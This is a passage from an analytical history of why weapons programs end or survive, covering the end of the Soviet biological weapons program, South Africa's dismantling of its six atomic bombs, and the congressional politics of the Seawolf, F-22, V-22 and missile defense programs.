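The Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, but the men who had run the program stayed in office. Two of them, including General Valentin Yevstigneev, who headed the 15th Directorate, advised the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, to continue it. Under American pressure, Yeltsin instead admitted that the program had existed, and on 11 April 1992 he ordered its end. He had put another of the old officials in charge of the commission overseeing the shutdown. Yeltsin promised the Americans and the British that he would dismiss such officials, but Leitenberg says he did not.

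After another scientist defected from Pasechnik's old institute, the United States and Britain pressed Russia into a Trilateral Statement in September 1992. Russia admitted that the violations had continued until that March and promised access to its military biological sites. Alibek, who had seen more of Biopreparat than Pasechnik had, defected that autumn. Much of what outsiders know about Biopreparat comes from his debriefing. He also warned that Russia was continuing parts of the program.

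Western teams visited non-military sites until 1994 and found what they expected, but they never got into the military sites. Russian negotiators insisted that the three governments first agree on rules, procedures and definitions for the visits. They also demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas, and this was awkward to refuse because the Trilateral Statement had promised reciprocity. By 1994 the Defence Ministry was reversing whatever Russian diplomats conceded. The talks ended in 1996, and Yeltsin told President Clinton to stop bothering him about the subject.

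Budget cuts and Western funding wound down the civilian part of the programme, which inspections had been unable to do. After Yeltsin's order and the collapse of the Russian economy, the government cut the institutes' budgets and left thousands of people unpaid. The Siberian institute, which had once employed 4,200 people, lost an estimated 3,500 between the late 1980s and 1994, and one near Moscow lost over half its staff between 1990 and 1996. Western governments paid to convert former Biopreparat and agricultural sites, and by 1998 a centre in Moscow was giving research grants to about a thousand biologists, though not all of them had worked on weapons. Some members of Congress feared that this money would help Russia keep its weapons teams together, but Leitenberg accepts that the converted sites went on to do legitimate work. Many of the scientists had wanted money for biology all along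 and would take it from anyone who offered it. The Defence Ministry's three institutes had no such reason to admit outsiders, and they were still closed to foreign inspectors when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

Russia has since withdrawn its admission. According to CISSM's *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* (2021), Yevstigneev began reviving old Soviet charges against the United States in 1998, while still running much the same organisation under a new name. Russia's official position under Vladimir Putin is that the Soviet Union did only defensive research. The United States does not accept this. The State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), published that April, named Russia, along with North Korea and Iran, as doing research that raised concerns about compliance with the Convention,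 according to The Washington Times (2025).

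## South Africa dismantles its atomic bombs

On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk told the South African parliament that his country had built six atomic bombs and had since dismantled them. No other state has built its own nuclear arsenal and then given all of it up. De Klerk had ordered the end of the program 14 months after an agreement that required Cuban troops to leave Angola, which suggests that the reduced threat contributed to his decision. He was also ending white minority rule, which gave him other reasons to get rid of the bombs.

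### The threat and the arsenal

*Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993) dates the decision to build a nuclear deterrent to 1974. The Soviet and Cuban threat de Klerk cited grew after Portugal gave up its colonies of Angola and Mozambique. Cuba sent troops to Angola from 1975, eventually 50,000 of them. South African forces were fighting there and in neighbouring Namibia, which South Africa ruled. The government also believed nobody would help if South Africa were attacked. Other states restricted arms sales to the country because of apartheid, its system of racial rule, and in 1976 the United States stopped supplying fuel for South Africa's research reactor.

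The project was older than most of these events. Waldo Stumpf (1995), who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, writes that the government approved research on nuclear explosives for peaceful uses in 1971 and that the aim officially became military only in about 1977. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program* records that both international inspectors and de Klerk dated the change to 1974. If Stumpf is right, the enemy in Angola replaced the peaceful rationale for a project that already had scientists, an enrichment plant and a test site in the Kalahari Desert. Robert Kelley's *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) quotes a South African colleague's explanation: "They did it because they could".

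In April 1978 the government adopted a strategy with three phases. First, it would neither confirm nor deny that it had a bomb. Second, if Cuban or other Soviet-backed forces threatened South African territory, it would confidentially tell the United States or another power about the bomb. Third, if that did not bring help, it would announce the bomb or test one underground. The strategy never got past the first phase, and officials have always said they did not intend to use the bombs in battle. They wanted them mainly to push Washington into intervening.

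Armscor, the state arms company, took over the work in 1979. Stumpf wrote that it built bombs at an orderly pace of less than one a year. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who inspected the remains for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1993, disagrees. He says that a safety fault, discovered in about 1982, left South Africa without a usable weapon until 1988, and that Armscor completed most of its bombs in 1988 and 1989. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, dates the first fully approved bomb to August 1987. Whichever date is right, South Africa fought through the worst years of the Angolan war with almost nothing it could have used, and its arsenal was ready at about the time the war ended. Kelley takes the slow repair as a sign that nobody thought the bombs vital.

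The government had already limited the program in September 1985, when President P. W. Botha capped it at seven bombs. Stumpf says the political situation had not noticeably improved, so a receding threat cannot explain this first limit. An official told the Institute for Science and International Security that Botha saw how far the costs could rise. Production of the seven bombs continued, however, and Kelley says that Armscor obtained money for a more advanced type of weapon in the same year.

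### From the Angola accords to disclosure

On 22 December 1988 South Africa, Cuba and Angola signed an agreement that provided for the Cuban withdrawal and for Namibia's independence, which followed in 1990. The agreement had little visible effect on the bomb program for most of 1989, and Armscor finished the main buildings of a new weapons laboratory. Kelley's chronology dates the end of production to February 1989, but Stumpf, who later chaired the committee that dismantled the bombs, dates the closure of the enrichment plant to 1 February 1990. De Klerk's speech supports the later date.

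De Klerk became president in September 1989. He had known about the bombs since his time as a minister responsible for atomic energy. In *South Africa* (Gulf News), an article he wrote after leaving office, he recalls that his foreign minister, Pik Botha, urged him to improve relations with the world by freeing Nelson Mandela and by giving up the bombs and joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He says he had already decided to do both. By November he had approved the dismantling in principle. On 2 February 1990 he told parliament that only a negotiated understanding with the leaders of the whole population could bring lasting peace (de Klerk, 1990, *Address by the State President, Mr FW de Klerk*). He signed the order to dismantle the bombs 24 days later.

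The dismantling began in July 1990 and was as secret as the weapons program had been. Armscor sent the uranium back to the Atomic Energy Corporation at night, and withdrew its military guards from the road after they made the neighbours curious. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. Stumpf says the country had fully dismantled the bombs by then, but he also says the last of the uranium went back on the night of 5 to 6 September, ten days before the country accepted international safeguards.

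Kelley found that the government stored the bombs, emptied of uranium, until 1993 in case it wanted to restart the program, though the Institute for Science and International Security dates the first destruction of components to 1992. De Klerk told parliament that an independent auditor, the physicist Wynand Mouton, had made sure that all hardware and design information was gone. According to Kelley, Mouton checked little beyond the uranium, and engineers destroyed the rest haphazardly.

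The treaty did not require South Africa to disclose what it had done before joining, and South African History Online reports that the government hoped never to admit it. But the inspectors who arrived in November 1991 found a large stock of weapons-grade uranium metal and concluded that South Africa had had a weapons program. News of the find leaked, and by late 1992 the African National Congress (ANC), Mandela's party, was accusing the government of hiding material. De Klerk complained in his speech that such charges were "beginning to take on the dimensions of a campaign" and harming the country's nuclear exports. The CIA's *South Africa* (1993) described his announcement as an attempt to end the scrutiny. In September 1993 the IAEA found the declared amount of highly enriched uranium consistent with what the plant could have produced.

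### Why de Klerk gave them up

De Klerk said the bombs had become "not only superfluous, but in fact an obstacle" to better foreign relations. He acted after the accords and as the Soviet bloc was breaking up, which fits the claim that they were superfluous. Yet in a later article he wrote that nuclear weapons had no value in the border wars South Africa was fighting, and wondered whether the arsenal had ever made sense. If the bombs were already useless in those wars, the end of the fighting cannot have made them superfluous. His argument works better for the diplomatic strategy, because once the Cubans were leaving there was no attack for Washington to stop.

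Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, drew on dozens of interviews with South African policymakers and found only weak support for the view that security threats explain the country's nuclear decisions. The timing of the main decisions fits that view, but the threat was remote, a nuclear deterrent could do little to counter it, and the government's ideas about how to use the bombs were confused.

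The wish to rejoin the world explains more of what de Klerk did than the reduced threat does. Stumpf writes that South African officials discussed the treaty with the Americans on and off through the 1980s, but thought that joining would bring no real benefit without political reform at home. Other countries would still have shunned South Africa over apartheid. Once de Klerk planned to end apartheid, the bombs became an obstacle to ending the country's isolation. That explains why he destroyed them and opened the country to inspectors. A government that had only stopped fearing the Cubans could have kept its six bombs in a vault. Liberman finds the case consistent with economic incentives of this kind, and by 1993 the United States had lifted its nuclear sanctions.

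A less flattering explanation is that white officials did not want to leave atomic bombs to a black government. De Klerk decided to scrap the bombs while he was preparing to negotiate with the ANC. South African History Online reports that some American and British officials believed this was the motive, but that most of those involved denied it and the records do not confirm it. South African officials destroyed about 12,000 documents, however, so the lack of written confirmation is weak evidence against it. The ANC had long opposed nuclear weapons (van Wyk and van Wyk, 2024), so it would not have been an obvious danger.

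The best evidence against the theory that the government dismantled the bombs to deny its successors a weapon is that it kept the uranium, which the ANC inherited. If that had been its main aim, it would have diluted or sold the uranium, the hardest part of a bomb to make. Still, the uranium was under inspection from September 1991, and no successor could have used it without the world finding out, so the motive may have played some part.

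A period in which the threat had ended but the regime had not changed would help separate these explanations. The closest example is the nine months between the accords and de Klerk's arrival, when P. W. Botha's government continued the program. This suggests that the accords alone were not enough to end it, but the evidence is thin, because the Cubans were withdrawing in stages and the Berlin Wall still stood. Liberman concludes that South Africa is not a critical test of the theories, because their predictions about it are weak and overlap. He is more confident that politicians, rather than officials or engineers, made the decisions both to build the bombs and to scrap them.

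### A small and secret constituency

Armscor's bomb factory had about 100 staff in the early 1980s, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, and only about 40 of them worked directly on the weapons. By 1989 it had 300 staff, half of them working on weapons. Armscor as a whole employed more than 30,000 people. By the end, the bomb factory cost $6 million to $7 million a year to run, and Stumpf put the cost of the whole program at about $200 million.

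Armscor's new site, the Advena Central Laboratories, was just opening when the program ended. Armscor meant to replace the seven bombs with seven improved ones by 2000. This would have stayed within Botha's cap and kept the factory in work indefinitely. Armscor told the Institute for Science and International Security that it had pursued more advanced designs partly to keep its specialists interested, and one official said that a decision to build them was ten years away. Kelley, however, thinks that Armscor's leaders wanted much more powerful weapons and knew that many people would lose their jobs once the factory had completed its order.

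South Africa's bomb program lacked the military sponsor that, in Sagan's account, nuclear scientists usually find. Kelley thinks the armed forces regarded the bombs as an expensive liability, and they did not object when de Klerk ended the program. American commanders had put up almost as little resistance when the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969.

Secrecy also made the program easier to end. Only a few ministers knew about the bombs, so no member of parliament could campaign for the factory, its workers could not protest in public, and de Klerk had to persuade almost nobody. But Liberman found that secrecy had earlier strengthened the nuclear establishment's influence, and in the Soviet Union it had protected the biological weapons program from doubters. Secrecy helps whichever side the insiders take, and in Pretoria, unlike in Moscow, the most powerful insider wanted to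 stop.

Half of Advena's workforce lost their jobs in 1991, and the two sites became commercial businesses, on a smaller scale than the managers had hoped. In 1993 Kelley found that the old bomb factory was making magnets whose size and strength suited uranium centrifuges. He thinks this work may have helped the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who supplied enrichment technology to Iran and Libya, when underemployed South African engineers were looking for work.

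### The uranium that stayed

De Klerk expected people to complain that the money spent on the program had been wasted. He told parliament that it had not been, because the enrichment technology would support a commercial industry and the uranium from the bombs would be used to make medical isotopes. South Africa did earn money from the isotopes, but the commercial enrichment plant closed in March 1995 because it could not compete on the world market.

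The Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) estimates that the country held more than 800 kilograms of highly enriched uranium when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, of which about 478 kilograms had gone to the weapons program. By 2015 about 220 kilograms of weapons-grade material remained at Pelindaba, the nuclear research centre near Pretoria, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *South Africa rebuffs repeated U.S. demands that it relinquish its nuclear explosives*. Armed raiders broke into the site in 2007. President Obama wrote to President Jacob Zuma in 2011 and 2013, asking him to trade weapons-usable uranium for reactor fuel, but Zuma did not agree.

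South Africa has kept this uranium, but its reasons have changed. Stumpf told the Center for Public Integrity that neither de Klerk's government nor the ANC had ever thought of handing over a commercially valuable material. In about 2009, South Africa began making its isotopes from low-enriched uranium, which cannot fuel a bomb. Officials then said that someone might yet discover a new commercial use for the old stock. The foreign minister, Maite Nkoana-Mashabane, said in IOL's *Uranium stockpile will stay in country* that surrendering it would amount to admitting that South Africa could not look after it. National pride probably explains more of the policy than isotope production does, and some South Africans have said openly that the stock gives the country the standing of a state that could build a bomb.

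The uranium from the bombs is in a secure vault under 24-hour IAEA surveillance, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019). Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024) reports that a government minister, Gwede Mantashe, confirmed that the country still had it but said that its level of enrichment was classified. In October 2026 the state nuclear company and an American-owned partner announced plans for a plant at Pelindaba, according to World Nuclear News' *Joint venture to produce HALEU in South Africa* (2026). The plant would make reactor fuel enriched beyond the usual level but well short of weapons grade, on the same site where the uranium from the bombs is still stored.

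## American Cold War weapons after the Soviet collapse

The United States cut its forces heavily as the Cold War ended. Niemi (2012), in *The F-22 Acquisition Program*, reports that the Defense Department's budget fell by 38 per cent after inflation between 1985 and 1997, and that spending on new weapons and equipment fell by two-thirds. The Air Force planned for 36 fighter wings in the 1980s, but by 1993 it had reduced the planned number to 20. Four rounds of closures between 1988 and 1995 shut 97 major bases. Members of Congress had found it almost impossible to close bases one at a time, so they let an independent commission draw up each list and limited themselves to accepting or rejecting it whole.

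President George H. W. Bush also ended several nuclear weapons programs. In September 1991 he cancelled plans to put MX missiles on trains, the mobile version of the small, single-warhead Midgetman missile, and a new short-range missile for bombers. In January 1992 he cancelled Midgetman altogether and capped the B-2 bomber at 20 aircraft. Midgetman was meant to survive a Soviet first strike by moving around on a truck. It was still in testing, so no production line depended on it.

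Measuring from 1985 makes the cuts look larger, because that was the peak of President Reagan's build-up. Foreign Policy In Focus pointed out around 2000 that military spending was still 90 per cent of its Cold War average, whereas the United States had cut its military budget by 90 per cent in the three years after the Second World War. It also cited a 1999 finding by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that the threat from enemy armour had fallen by 80 per cent since 1990 while the Pentagon's stocks of its more advanced anti-armour weapons had grown.

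### The Seawolf submarine

The Seawolf was an attack submarine, faster and much quieter than the ones it would replace. Its main mission was to hunt Soviet ballistic-missile submarines, according to a news report reprinted in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1992 and 1993* (1991). The Navy originally planned to build 29, but by the summer of 1991 it expected to build 12, for $33.6 billion.

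In January 1992 President Bush announced that he would end the Seawolf program after the first submarine, and in March he asked Congress to cancel the funding it had already approved for more (GAO). The Seawolf accounted for $17 billion of the $42 billion he hoped to save on weapons over five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aerospace & Defense*. Its builder, the Electric Boat shipyard in Groton, Connecticut, expected to lay off 10,000 of its 17,000 workers by 1997.

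Daniel Inouye, the Hawaii Democrat who chaired the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, made the fullest case against Bush's request in *The Future of American Submarine Production the SSN21-'Seawolf'* (1992). He agreed that the end of the Soviet Union might justify stopping the program, but only after three submarines. He said the Seawolf would help against the quiet diesel submarines that regional powers were buying, and that engineers and welders could not keep their skills by working on paper designs.

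Inouye also argued that cancelling would cost more than the $2.9 billion Bush wanted to recover. He counted $1.9 billion in payments to contractors for broken contracts, $500 million to $1.5 billion for shutting the shipyard, and $1 billion that the Navy had already spent, for a total of $3.4 billion to $4.4 billion. The $1 billion is a sunk cost and does not belong in the total unless the administration had wrongly counted it as recoverable. Without it, cancelling would have cost $2.4 billion to $3.4 billion, about as much as it would have saved. Inouye's other figures were shaky too, because the Navy's estimate of the contract payments had risen from $450 million to $1.9 billion within months, and a Navy official admitted that he had not known the figure when he recommended cancellation.

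The arguments in the press were blunter. The Naval Submarine League's *In the News*, a digest of articles from that spring, includes a New York Times editorial that called "Jobs, jobs, jobs" the contractors' rallying cry and said the submarine's mission had disappeared with the Soviet threat. Everett Pyatt, who had run shipbuilding at the Navy Department, wrote that the "industrial mobilization base" meant jobs in an election year, but he thought the country would have to keep building submarines if it ever wanted more.

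The House voted to build one more Seawolf submarine. A Senate committee voted for two and proposed cutting missile defense research and the B-2 to cover part of the cost. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney accepted a compromise. In the June 1992 law, according to GAO, Congress took back $1,150 million for the third submarine, kept $1,076 million for the second, and gave the Navy $540 million to preserve the submarine industry.

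The Navy spent $540 million on parts for a third Seawolf submarine. In March 1993, President Clinton said the design was bigger than a "declining Soviet threat" required, and D'Amato (1993), in *The Third 'Seawolf'*, told the Senate that the program was dead. But later that year, Clinton's Defense Department reviewed all its forces and concluded that a third Seawolf was the best way to fill a seven-year gap before work began on a cheaper class.

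The Congressional Budget Office's *Submarine Program Issues* (1995) states that "Industrial considerations dominated the decision" to build a third Seawolf submarine. The Navy had 83 attack submarines and needed between 45 and 55. Cancelling the third Seawolf would have saved $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion after shutdown and restart costs, or at least $600 million using the Navy's own estimate of those costs. GAO opposed building the submarine because officials had not yet agreed on what threat future submarines would face. Congress funded it anyway, but voted only $700 million of the $1,507 million requested for 1996, according to the Naval Submarine League.

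Keeping the industry alive was a new justification, and a fairly honest one, since officials said openly that the Navy did not yet need the boat. The assumption that Electric Boat had to survive was weaker. The Newport News yard in Virginia could also build nuclear submarines, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that moving all the work there would save between $2.4 billion and $3.7 billion over the life of the next class and eliminate at most 3,300 jobs. The Navy wanted a second yard in case of an accident and to allow competition. The budget office accepted these reasons but gave little weight to the Navy's third argument, that two yards could expand production in a crisis, because a submarine takes six years to build.

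War on the Rocks describes the third Seawolf submarine as the bridge to the Virginia class, which the Navy began building in 1998. But it did not save most of the jobs at Electric Boat, which employed over 22,000 people in 1992 and expected to have only about 6,000 by 1998, even with the third Seawolf.

### The F-22 fighter

In 1981 the Air Force said it needed a new fighter to replace the F-15. The Soviets had more aircraft, and by the mid-1980s their newest, the MiG-29 and Su-27, flew about as well as the F-15. The Air Force wanted stealthy fighters that could shoot down many times their own number over Europe, and it planned to buy 750.

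| Year | Planned number | Who cut it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 648 | The Bush administration, in its first cuts after the Cold War |
| 1993 | 442 | The Clinton administration, to match a smaller Air Force |
| 1997 | 339 | The Clinton administration, because of the cost and because each F-22 could do more than an F-15 |
| 2003 | 276 | The Air Force, because costs rose while Congress kept a limit on total spending |
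| 2004 | 183 | Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who thought more F-22s did not suit his plans for the armed forces |
| 2009 | 187 | Defense Secretary Robert Gates, who ended production after the Air Force had won four more |

Niemi, who was an Air Force officer, thinks the service missed its best chance to rethink the F-22 in 1990 and 1991. Cheney ordered a review of major weapons in January 1990, after Moscow had given up control of Eastern Europe. A year later, in the Gulf War, F-15s shot down 31 Iraqi aircraft without losing any in air combat, while missiles and guns on the ground brought down 13 American aircraft. The Air Force signed the F-22 development contract in August 1991 without changing the requirements.

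GAO's auditors challenged the need for the F-22 in 1993 and 1994. They looked at seven countries whose air forces the United States might have to fight. Apart from China, none had more than 460 fighters, and none had more than a handful as good as the F-15. The auditors recommended delaying the new aircraft by seven years. The Air Force replied with thousands of simulated battles in which two F-15s faced eight advanced Soviet fighters of a type that never went into production. The simulations did not address the auditors' doubt that any such enemy would exist.

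The Air Force kept changing the threat it cited to justify the F-22. Its leaders first cited Russian fighters that other countries might buy, and even France's Rafale. They then cited air operations over Bosnia, where pilots faced no advanced aircraft. In *The F-22*, Costigan (1997) defended the plane as a weapon for regional wars, in which an enemy might use chemical or biological weapons to slow the arrival of American forces. After 2000, the Air Force no longer based its case mainly on a threat. It had divided its squadrons into ten groups that took turns going abroad, and it said that each group needed a squadron of F-22s, for a total of 381 planes including spares and trainers.

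To win over a sceptical Pentagon official in the early 1990s, the Air Force also added the ability to drop two 1,000-pound bombs, for only $6.5 million. In 2002 it renamed the aircraft the F/A-22, where the A stood for attack, and in 2005 it changed the name back to F-22. The F-22 mostly fails Wallander's check, because the Air Force changed little else to suit the new purpose. Its pilots did not get a radar that could find ground targets until late 2011, and it flew no missions in Iraq, Afghanistan or Libya in the years Niemi covers. Niemi thinks a genuine redesign in 1991 would have given the Air Force a more useful aircraft, and probably more of them.

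Niemi contrasts the F-22 with the F/A-18E/F Super Hornet, which the Navy developed during the same years. The Navy had not designed the Super Hornet against any particular enemy, so it could justify buying the plane to replace worn-out aircraft, regardless of what happened to the Soviet Union. By 2008 the Navy had paid $94 million for each Super Hornet, including development, and the Air Force had paid $350 million for each F-22.

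Congress could have ended the F-22 but limited its cost instead. In the defense bill for 1998, it capped spending on production at $43.4 billion, which was too little for 339 aircraft even by the Air Force's estimate. Each cost overrun then reduced the number of aircraft the Air Force could buy. Niemi sees the cap as a way for members to restrain the program without offending the districts where it was built. In 1999 Representative Jerry Lewis, a California Republican, persuaded his subcommittee to remove the money for the first six production aircraft, but within a year Congress had agreed to pay for ten.

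Gates dismissed the Air Force's civilian and military heads in 2008, and Niemi thinks their stubborn support for the F-22 was a large part of the reason. In July 2009, after President Obama had threatened a veto, the Senate voted 58 to 40 against buying seven more F-22s. Saxby Chambliss, a Republican from Georgia, and Christopher Dodd, a Democrat from Connecticut, led the senators who wanted to buy them. Lockheed Martin assembled the aircraft in Georgia, and workers in Connecticut made its engines.

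The F-22 program survived the Soviet collapse with its design nearly intact, but the collapse reduced the number of aircraft by three-quarters. This looks more like the reverse of the realist account, in which bureaucratic fights settle only the numbers.

### Missile defense

In March 1983 Reagan proposed a defense that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative, aimed to stop an attack by thousands of Soviet warheads. In January 1991, with the Soviet Union weakening and Iraq firing missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, Bush narrowed the program to Global Protection Against Limited Strikes, a plan to stop up to about 200 warheads launched by accident, without orders, or from a smaller country. Clinton's first defense secretary, Les Aspin, abolished the Strategic Defense Initiative's office in 1993, after some $30 billion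 of spending, and moved most of the effort to defending troops abroad.

Two official assessments then disagreed about when a new enemy would appear. In 1995 American intelligence agencies estimated that for the next 15 years no country beyond the existing nuclear powers would have a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states. Republicans in Congress, who wanted a national missile defense, set up a commission chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, who was then out of office. It reported in July 1998 that North Korea or Iran could have such a missile within about five years of deciding to build one, perhaps with little warning. Six weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan.

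By 2000 both parties wanted some kind of missile defense system. Foreign Policy In Focus put the price at $60 billion for the version Al Gore supported and at least $120 billion for George W. Bush's. Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor. Bush withdrew from the 1972 treaty with Moscow that limited missile defenses, and in 2004 the first interceptors went into silos in Alaska. North Korea did not test a missile that could reach the American mainland until 2017, so the 1995 estimate proved right. But interceptors take years to develop, and waiting until the threat was certain would have meant starting late.

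The new justification for missile defense was better than the F-22's because officials changed the system to fit it. Reagan's planners had imagined thousands of interceptors, many of them in orbit, but the system built to defend against North Korea had 44, all on the ground.

President Trump revived the larger ambition in January 2025, when he ordered a shield against missiles of every kind, from Russia and China as well as smaller states. He later named it Golden Dome and said in May 2025 that it would cost $175 billion and take three years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that carrying out the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. A full-scale Russian or Chinese attack could still overwhelm the system, according to the Washington Examiner's *Golden Dome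 estimated to cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years*.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, described a narrower aim in September 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first stage, due by 2028, will use existing weapons against a "rogue nation" or a surprise attack on the country's leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, will rely on new technology. Guetlein expects to spend $185 billion over ten years. Twelve contractors have passed the first ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests will start in 2027. Because Russia and China are still threats, the program cannot be said to have outlived its threat. Its aim shrank because stopping a full attack was beyond any likely budget, and it is now close to the purpose that President George H. W. Bush gave missile defense in 1991.

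Some of Golden Dome is older work under a new name. Bloomberg Government's *Golden Dome Funds Hide in Fiscal 2026 Missile Defense Line Items* (2026) found dozens of new and existing missile defense programs in the 2026 budget, worth about $36 billion, but few mentions of Golden Dome. Congress has a Golden Dome Caucus. Its chairman, Jeff Crank, represents Colorado Springs, a centre of military space work.

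For 2027 Trump asked for about $17 billion for Golden Dome, nearly all of it through a special budget procedure that Republicans could use without Democratic votes. The House bill included only the $398 million requested through the ordinary budget, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. In November a draft bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee provided $9.4 billion in ordinary funds. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* that the committee, which Republicans control, said relying on the special procedure threatened the program's success.

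### How a constituency defends a weapon

Some contractors build support for a weapon by spreading the work across many states. Lockheed Martin placed F-22 jobs in more than 45 states, according to Foreign Policy In Focus, and gave $2.4 million to candidates through its political action committee in the 1996 elections, more than any other arms exporter. Spreading the work usually makes a weapon more expensive, because parts have to travel and more firms take a profit, but a legislator who wants to cancel it will probably have constituents who work on it.

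The political scientist James Kurth gave a simpler explanation in a 1973 article, *Why We Buy the Weapons We Do*. He noticed that when a large aerospace production line finished one contract, the government soon gave it another, usually for a similar weapon. Lockheed's line for the Polaris submarine missile, for example, went on to build Poseidon. Kurth called this the follow-on imperative. Officials regard a big production line as a national resource that would be hard to rebuild, so the approaching end of one contract becomes a reason to award the next. The new weapon resembles the old one because that is what the line is set up to make.

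The third Seawolf fits Kurth's account closely, since officials bought it to fill a gap between contracts. The F-35 also fits, since Lockheed Martin builds it in the Fort Worth plant that used to make the F-16. But some production lines do close. In 1989 Cheney decided to stop buying the Navy's F-14 fighter from Grumman, on Long Island. Grumman's supporters in Congress won only 18 more aircraft, and Northrop bought the company in 1994.

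Cheney did less well against the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. In April 1989 he removed it from the budget because ordinary helicopters could do the job for less. The Soviet Union still existed and he objected to the cost, so the dispute tested the V-22's political support rather than the threat that justified it. Bell was building it in Texas and Boeing near Philadelphia, with suppliers in more than 40 states. The Marine Corps wanted it to replace helicopters from the 1960s, and retired Marines could argue for it when serving officers could not.

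Congress restored the money for the V-22 in each of the next four budgets. Cheney did not spend all of it, and in 1992 the head of GAO told Congress that Cheney was withholding it unlawfully. A prototype crashed that July, killing seven people. Even so, the administration gave way before the November election and signed a new development contract. Clinton also supported the aircraft during the campaign. The Marines first took the V-22 to war in Iraq in 2007.

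Curt Weldon, a Republican whose district lay beside the Boeing plant, was one of the V-22's main defenders. By 1997 he chaired a House panel on weapons research and, as Costigan reports, complained about the new fighters that "we haven't been given a threat that warrants these programs". He may have been right about both the V-22 and the fighters, but he fought to save the aircraft built near his voters.

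### Do votes follow jobs?

Political scientists have tested this by comparing how well congressional votes on a weapon are predicted by the money it would bring to each member's state or district and by the member's ideology, usually measured by votes on other subjects. Robert Bernstein and William Anthony (1974) studied the Senate's votes on an early missile defense system between 1968 and 1970 and found that ideology mattered far more than contracts. Richard Fleisher (1985) found that ideology also mattered most in Senate votes on the B-1 bomber, though the economic benefits had some effect. James Lindsay (1990) reached much the same conclusion about nuclear weapons in general.

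These results suggest that members of Congress do not always vote for weapons to protect jobs. But the three studies cover nuclear weapons and missile defense during the Cold War, the subjects on which members had the strongest convictions. Jobs could have more influence on votes for a submarine that the Navy admitted it did not need, which would fit the link between district jobs and military spending in *The American Warfare State*.

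The method also has trouble detecting the contractors' tactic of spreading work across many states. If a fighter brings work to 45 states, nearly every senator has some reason to support it, and differences between the states will predict little even if jobs influence everyone. Jobs in other states can also influence a senator's vote. Inouye represented Hawaii, which built no submarines, so a study using this method would count his support for the Seawolf as a vote on principle. It may have been, but as chairman of a spending committee he could also expect colleagues from the states that benefited to remember the favour. When he finished speaking, Senator John Chafee of Rhode Island, where Electric Boat also had a plant, thanked him on behalf of "all of us from the States affected". Chafee's colleague Claiborne Pell said that, "speaking parochially", the speech would comfort his constituents.

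Jobs probably affect whether a weapon comes to a vote, and how long a doubtful program lasts, more than they affect how most members vote. Dodd opposed a president of his own party over the F-22 in 2009, which is hard to explain without the engine factory in his state, but the jobs did not win him a majority.

### Whether anyone expected Russia and China to return

Defenders of these weapons have a stronger argument now than in 1992, because Russia has invaded Ukraine and China has built a large modern navy and air force. The National Security Journal's *The Seawolf-Class Will Always Be the F-22 Raptor of Submarines* mentions the view that the United States would worry less about submarine numbers today if it had built all 29 Seawolfs.

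Some people foresaw a new rival. In 1992 the head of the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, Admiral Bruce DeMars, testified that the former Soviet submarine fleet was intact and still the world's largest. A draft Pentagon strategy leaked that March made preventing a new rival, in the former Soviet Union or elsewhere, the first aim of American policy. The Defense Department's 1997 review noted that some people thought Russia or China might become a global competitor after 2015, which was a good forecast. The same review nonetheless cut planned purchases of the F-22 fighter from 442 to 339.

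Most of the arguments at the time were vaguer. General Merrill McPeak, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Congress that he did not know where the Air Force would have to fight in 2010, only that he wanted to fight over the enemy's territory. That is a fair argument for hedging, but it would justify almost any weapon in any quantity. The evidence from Russia mostly suggested that the threat was shrinking. In the spring of 1992 Russian admirals came to the United States to sell scrap metal from old nuclear submarines, and one of them announced a plan to scrap 150 by 2000. In 1995 the Navy Secretary, John Dalton, still spoke of a growing undersea threat, according to the Naval Submarine League, but GAO found no agreement that year on what the threat would be.

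By the time F-22 production ended, the argument that China justified the aircraft no longer depended on hindsight. *Slowing Military Change* (Alach 2008), a monograph for the US Army War College, already described China as the greatest threat to American power. In July 2009 Gates defended his decision to end production by saying that China would have no fighters of the F-22's generation by 2020. China flew its first, the J-20, in January 2011, while Gates was visiting Beijing, and put it into service in 2017. On this point the F-22's supporters judged better than Gates did.

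The claim that the Seawolf was meant for the Chinese navy is mostly hindsight, and the timing weakens it. The Congressional Budget Office assumed that a submarine lasts about 30 years, so boats delivered from the late 1990s onwards would now be nearing the end of their lives, just as the Chinese navy has become strong. A government that expected a rival in 2020 but not in 2000 would have done better to keep its designers and shipyards working slowly and build the submarines later, which is roughly what the United States did.

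The United States took less care to preserve its ability to build the F-22. The Air Force stored the tools when the production line closed, but the workers and suppliers moved on. In 2017 the Air Force told Congress that 194 more aircraft would cost about $50 billion, and it did not reopen the line.

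## Sunk costs and escalation of commitment in weapons buying

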